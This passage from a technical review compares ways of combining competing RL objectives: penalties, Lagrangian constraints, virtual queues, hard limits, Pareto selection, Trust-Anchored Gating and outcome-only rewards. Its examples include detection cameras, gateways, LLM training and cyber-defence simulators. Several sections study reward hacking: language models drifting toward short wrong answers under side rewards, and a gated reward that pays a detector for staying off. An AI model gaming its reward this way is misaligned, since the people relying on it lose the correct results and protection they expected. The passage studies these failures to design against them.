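Separate penalties for each class mostly solve this, but Golla and colleagues found an easily overlooked error in how designers set them. Many rewards also give a bonus for meeting the limit, so a late task loses the bonus and incurs the penalty. With a bonus of 1 and penalties of 10 and 2, a late critical task lowers the reward by 11 and a late analytics task lowers it by 3, which makes the ratio 3.7 instead of the intended 5. Penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 would restore the ratio and keep the average penalty the same. With these corrected penalties, a perfect learner would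 come within 0.13% of the optimum.

Trained agents did much worse. In the smallest system, agents trained with PPO and separate penalties finished 9% to 11% above the optimum. In the larger systems they finished 41% to 76% above it, and a tuned hand-written rule beat their average. Training one agent ten times longer did not close the gap. A version of PPO with Lagrange multipliers and reachable targets did no better than the fixed penalties. The remaining losses in these systems came mainly from imperfect learning, and a constraint does not make learning easier.

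A constraint can also protect the wrong term, such as a side reward instead of correctness. Li and colleagues included a Lagrangian method in their tests of language models with two rewards. The agent received the correctness reward plus ν times the side reward, and ν rose whenever fewer than half the answers earned the side reward.

These runs collapsed in all four mathematics settings with the Qwen models. With the brevity reward, pass@4 ended at 0.140 on the 1.7B model and 0.222 on the 4B model, far below the results from training on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, it ended at 0.035 and 0.040, respectively. Both Llama models also collapsed with the negative-answer reward, but kept more than 60% accuracy with the brevity reward.

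The constraint set a minimum for the side reward and none for correctness, so these runs do not test a minimum recall. They do show that adding a constraint to the objective does not by itself protect correctness. Once every answer earned the side reward, ν fell by 0.025 per update, from 0.5 to zero in about twenty updates. The models then trained on correctness alone but did not recover. They may no longer have written enough long answers to rediscover reasoning. A recall limit could fail in the same way if it takes effect after the agent has stopped trying the heavy detector.

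### Virtual queues for long-run budgets

A device with a battery often has an energy budget that it must meet on average. Lyapunov optimisation, a method from queueing theory, enforces such a budget with a virtual queue, which is a running total of overspending. *Multi-Tier UAV Edge Computing for Low Altitude Networks Towards Long-Term Energy Stability* (2025) uses this queue for drones:

Q(n+1) = max(Q(n) + E(n) − B, 0),

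where E(n) is the energy used in step n and B is the budget per step. For a camera, the controller could then pick the setting that maximises

V × detection − Q × energy.

The number V sets how heavily the controller weighs detection against energy use above budget so far. Dividing the expression by V gives an ordinary weighted sum with an energy weight of Q/V. This weight therefore rises after heavy energy use and falls after light use, even in a finished system.

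With the three camera settings, a budget of 6 joules and V = 10, the controller starts with ten heavy frames, which raise Q to 40. It then uses the low-energy setting whenever Q is above 38.9. It soon repeats a nine-frame cycle of five heavy and four low-energy frames, which averages exactly 6 joules and 79.4% detection. A fixed energy weight could not reliably produce this mixture.

The guarantee follows from adding up the queue's changes. Each step raises Q by at least E(n) − B, so if Q starts at zero, total energy over n steps is at most nB + Q(n), and the average per step is at most B + Q(n)/n. *Digital Twin-Assisted Task Offloading and Resource Allocation in ISAC-Enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2025) explains that the system meets its long-run budget if the queue remains stable. In the camera example, Q never exceeds 42, so the camera's total energy use never exceeds its cumulative budget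 by more than 42 joules.

The designer still has to choose V, even in systems that combine the queue with learned agents, such as the rescue drones in *Task Assignment and Exploration Optimization for Low Altitude UAV Rescue* (2025). But a poor choice of V does less harm than a poor energy weight. With V = 1, the camera alternates between heavy and light frames, uses 5.5 joules on average and detects 77.5% of objects, leaving part of its energy budget unused. With V = 100, it starts with 98 heavy frames and exceeds its budget by 392 joules before it processes a light one. Both settings meet the budget in the long run.

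A queue can also control delay. The system in *MoS* (Li, Fan and Zhu, 2026) sends video, written descriptions or both from a camera to a large model in the cloud. For each short segment, the controller weighs expected accuracy against the lateness accumulated in the queue. In tests with recorded mobile connections, the system reduced latency violations by up to 94.3% and raised accuracy by up to 60.4% compared with other streaming methods. Some of the improvement probably comes from sending text over slow connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the queue.

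The latency guarantee in *MoS* covers the long-run average, so individual segments can still be very late. An energy queue on a gateway has a similar weakness. An attacker could send traffic that keeps the heavy detector busy until Q is high, then start the real attack while the gateway is saving energy. The gateway would stay within its energy budget, but its detection would be worse during the attack.

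Designers can also add a queue for quality. *Semantic Communication based on Generative AI* (2025) uses one queue for average delay and another for an average quality score. A recall queue would grow after missed objects and push the controller towards the heavy setting, but updating it would again require knowing what the detector had missed. Because the queue would track an average, good detection during a quiet week could also offset poor detection during an attack.

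### Hard limits on the agent's choices

A designer can remove an unacceptable setting from the agent's options, so that the agent can never use it, even during training, however much reward the setting would earn.

Wu and colleagues restrict their phone-based system in this way before the agent starts learning. A separate program limits how many frames the agent may skip. For driving, they suggest a response at least once every 12 frames, because the system has about 400 milliseconds to react. They also cap how much of the detector the agent may prune, for example once accuracy has fallen by 5%. Within those limits, the agent still maximises a weighted sum.

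For the camera with three settings, a designer could require the heavy setting at least once in every 12 frames. The camera would then use that setting at least twice while an object is visible for 24 frames. If misses on separate frames were independent, it would miss the object both times in 0.25% of cases. With a low-energy setting for the frames in between, the camera would use an average of 1.75 joules per frame. This rule depends only on a frame counter, whereas the safety rule in *RAMS* depends on what a weak detector finds.

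Limiting each choice separately does not necessarily limit their combined effect. With the slower detector, SSD, Wu and colleagues measured an mAP of 52.9 when they processed every frame. Their system reached 50.0 in normal use but only 41.5 when they restricted the phone to low processor speeds, because it then had to save more time by skipping frames and pruning. Average accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to accuracy in fog.

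Statistical methods can define a limit more precisely. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (2025) considers a setting where a sensor must receive each result before the next frame begins and nobody can observe the true labels. Conformal methods use past cases with known answers to set thresholds with a stated error rate. The paper assumes that frames are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A camera could break both assumptions, because neighbouring frames are usually very similar and its first winter can change the distribution.

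### Priority orderings

With a strict priority ordering, the agent maximizes detection first and uses energy only to choose between options that detect equally well. This almost never saves energy, because two measured detection rates are rarely identical. Practical versions therefore let the agent choose among all options whose detection rate is within some tolerance of the best.

The routing rule of Alqahtani and colleagues works this way, allowing accuracy to fall up to a set margin below the best available. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the rule would choose the middle setting of the three-setting camera, which no weighted sum can select.

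The margin replaces the weight, but the result can be just as sensitive to it. Among the drone classifiers, a margin of 1 percentage point selects ResNet50, while a margin of 0.9 points selects DenseNet161, which uses almost seven times as much energy. Still, an owner can judge an acceptable loss of accuracy more easily than a weight in points per joule.

When current choices affect later frames, the agent has to compare expected returns instead of single results. It can first learn Q-values for detection, then keep the actions whose value is within δ of the best and pick the one with the lowest expected energy use. But it may give up as much as δ at every step, so even a small margin can lead to a total loss of δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ at a discount factor γ of 0.95.

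The order must also reflect what the owner wants. If recall comes first and false alarms second, a gateway may block many legitimate users to catch one more attack. Requiring a minimum level of performance on both measures, and considering energy use last, avoids this.

### Choosing after training

Designers can also postpone the choice of weights by training many policies, measuring detection, delay and energy separately for each, and letting the owner pick one. Before choosing, the owner can see, for example, that two more percentage points of recall would double energy use.

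The simplest method trains a separate agent for each of many weightings. According to Golla and colleagues, Di Cicco and colleagues did this with PPO for systems that share work between local servers and the cloud, and approximated the Pareto front between accepted requests, latency and energy. However, if every agent uses a weighted-sum reward and a deterministic policy, the set still misses trade-offs on concave parts of the front.

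For small systems, dynamic programming can calculate the Pareto front exactly. Golla and colleagues' model with five local servers has 23.6 million states, and solving it once takes 3.4 seconds. An owner could use such a model to check which trade-offs are possible before training an agent. But each extra server multiplies the number of queue states by nine, and a camera would also need a reliable model of what appears in the street.

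Testing errors matter more when an owner chooses from many policies. Suppose the owner requires 90% recall and tests each policy on 100 attacks. A policy with a true recall of 87% passes about 23% of the time. If ten such policies had independent test errors, the chance of at least one passing would be 93%. Testing them all on the same attacks lowers that chance because the errors are less independent, but the owner should still test the chosen policy on fresh attacks.

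### Crediting savings only after success

Several rewards already withhold credit for savings when the main task fails. SensorDrop gives its data bonus only for a correct label, and InstaNAS does the same for speed. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), in October 2026. One reward acts as the anchor, and the others count only when the agent earns it. With an anchor P and one side reward A, each either 0 or 1, the combined reward is

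R = P × (1 + bA) / (1 + b),

where b sets the size of the bonus. At b = 1, a correct and fast program earns 1, a correct but slow one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns nothing. For several side rewards, the formula adds a term bA for each in the numerator and a term b for each in the denominator.

The agent needs some reward for a correct but slow answer. Li and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that gives credit only when the agent earns both rewards. With the brevity reward, performance under this rule collapsed on both Qwen models, with pass@4 at 0.142 and 0.219. A long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one under the rule, so the model gets no credit for learning to solve the problem before it learns to be brief.

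TAG also removes the mechanism that made small weights ineffective in GRPO. When a group contains no correct answer, every answer earns zero, so brief wrong answers gain no advantage. The model learns nothing from such a group, but is no longer pushed towards guessing. In the mathematical model with an easy and a hard action, Li and colleagues prove that training under TAG settles on the hard action from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. This holds for every positive b, provided the hard action sometimes succeeds on the main task and the two rewards do not always occur together.

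#### How the method picks the anchor

If designers do not know which reward to trust, TAG uses short trial runs to choose one. It trains a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original. The reward that moved the model least becomes the anchor. Li and colleagues reason that an easily exploited reward tends to produce strange behaviour that the original model almost never shows.

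The method measures distance as the reverse KL divergence per token on text from the newly trained copy, so the comparison includes any strange new behaviour. In every test, the copy trained on the side reward moved at least 2.8 times as far as the one trained on correctness. Measuring on text from the original model was unreliable because that text rarely contains the new behaviour. In the brevity test on the 4B model, that measure would have selected brevity.

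Each trial generated about 7.5% as many answers as the main training run. The designer of a detection system can usually skip the trials, because detection is clearly the main goal. Running them even risks making energy the anchor. This could happen if a camera's starting policy already uses the lightest detector on most frames, because training on energy alone would then change the policy very little.

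#### What gating preserved

In the test that rewarded programs for running in under 60 milliseconds, TAG kept correctness and saved some time:

| Training | Pass@4, 1.7B | Running time, 1.7B | Pass@4, 4B | Running time, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.593 | 486 ms |
| Equal weights | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| TAG | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.595 | 434 ms |

The test used only 185 problems, so the small gain in correctness on the 1.7B model may be due to chance. The share of programs that were correct and faster than a human reference solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5% on the 4B model, but hardly changed on the 1.7B model.

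Shortening answers reduced performance more clearly. TAG cut answer length by 33% on the 1.7B model, where pass@4 fell from 0.481 to 0.453, and by 44% on the 4B model, where it fell from 0.634 to 0.581. On the 1.7B model, the share of answers that were short and wrong rose from about 7% to 39%. The model had apparently learned to be brief even on problems where brevity earned no reward. The Llama models had larger losses, with accuracy falling from 77% to 66% and 63%.

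Li and colleagues state that TAG needs one reward that deserves priority, so it does not yet handle tasks with several main goals or none. They also note that the trial runs add computation, and that a small change from the original model does not prove that a reward matches the true goal. Their proofs cover only a one-step task with two all-or-nothing rewards.

The proof also assumes that the easy and hard actions have the same chance of earning both rewards. A gateway breaks this assumption because a detector that is switched off is correct and uses little energy whenever there is no attack. In the earlier example with 100 attacks in 10,000 windows, if b is 1, switching the detector off earns 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 per window, while running it earns 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. Gating on accuracy therefore gives the gateway a higher reward for leaving the detector off, even though it then misses every attack.

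Giving attacks and harmless windows equal total weight only partly solves the problem. The switched-off detector then scores 0.5 and the running one 0.965/(1 + b), so running the detector is better only if b is below 0.93. A gateway could also give the savings bonus only in windows with real attacks, but this again requires labels.

### Rewarding only the outcome

Another approach removes the competing terms and rewards the result. Ballotta and colleagues did this for delay by scoring the error in the final position estimate. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether such simple rewards also produce better agents for defending networks.

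The researchers trained agents in Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 computers. The attacker tries to take over another computer on 90% of steps and always succeeds unless the defender interferes. At each step, the defender can scan the network, restore a computer or place a decoy. The researchers compared five rewards, trained agents 25 times with each reward in each setup, and tested every finished policy on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

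Bates and colleagues compared the agents by counting compromised computers, a score that doesn't depend on the training reward. Comparing returns would have been meaningless because each reward uses a different scale. In each step, they counted after each side's move and took the higher number. If an attacker takes over a third computer and the defender restores it within the same step, the score is 3, although a reward calculated at the end of the step would count only 2.

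The table gives the average score over all network sizes and orders of play, where lower is better.

| Reward per step | Computers compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if none is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 for each compromised computer, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 for each compromised computer | 6.29 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 |

The reward with action penalties resembles the rewards designers normally write for such simulators. It subtracts 0.5 for restoring a computer, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues argue that such detailed rewards can bias agents towards worse policies.

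In at least one setup, though, the detailed reward favoured the better policy. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the reward for a clean network learned to restore a computer at every step, which left none compromised at the end of any step. That policy would earn −50 per episode under the detailed reward, all from restores, whereas the agents trained on the detailed reward averaged −657.8. They had failed to find the better policy, which the simpler reward made easier to find.

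The reward that only penalises a complete takeover did worst, even though it is as simple as the best ones. It does not penalise a defender that saves only one computer out of 50. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward earned an average of zero, the highest possible return, while more than nine computers were compromised. Bates and colleagues also point out that complete takeovers become rarer as the defender improves, so the agent has less to learn from.

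The reward for a clean network can also be too rare. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, describes a setup in which the defender moves first and has no decoys. The network then stays clean only when the attacker does nothing, which happens on 10% of steps. In a network of 50 computers, agents trained on this reward left 12.7 compromised, while agents that lost a point for each compromised computer left 8.3.

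#### A more realistic network

The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 computers in three sections. Agents trained on the simple reward for keeping the attacker out scored 1.29, compared with 1.41 for the simulator's standard detailed reward. In the worst 5% of results, the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised computers compared with 2.02 for the detailed reward.

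The two groups of agents also protected different computers. Agents trained with the simple reward kept attackers mostly on ordinary users' computers. Attackers gained high-level access to the company's more important enterprise computers 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the standard reward. But they disrupted the operational server, their final target, 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. The score is independent of the training reward, but it counts every computer equally, so it does not reflect an owner's view that this server matters most.

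Agents trained on the simple reward restored computers 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for agents trained on the standard reward, even though only the standard reward penalised restoring. Bates and colleagues present this as evidence that agents can use actions with drawbacks sparingly without a penalty. The pattern reversed in Yawning Titan when the attacker moved first, with 100 restores per episode under the simple reward and 81 under the detailed one. An owner who needs a firm limit on restores should therefore set one explicitly rather than rely on the simple reward.

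Bates and colleagues caution that both simulators are much simpler than real networks and that their simulated attackers take turns and follow fixed strategies. Their score requires complete knowledge of which computers are compromised, so it can guide training and testing but not a live system. They attribute part of the success of simple rewards to each episode beginning with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives rewards early and only has to learn how to keep them.
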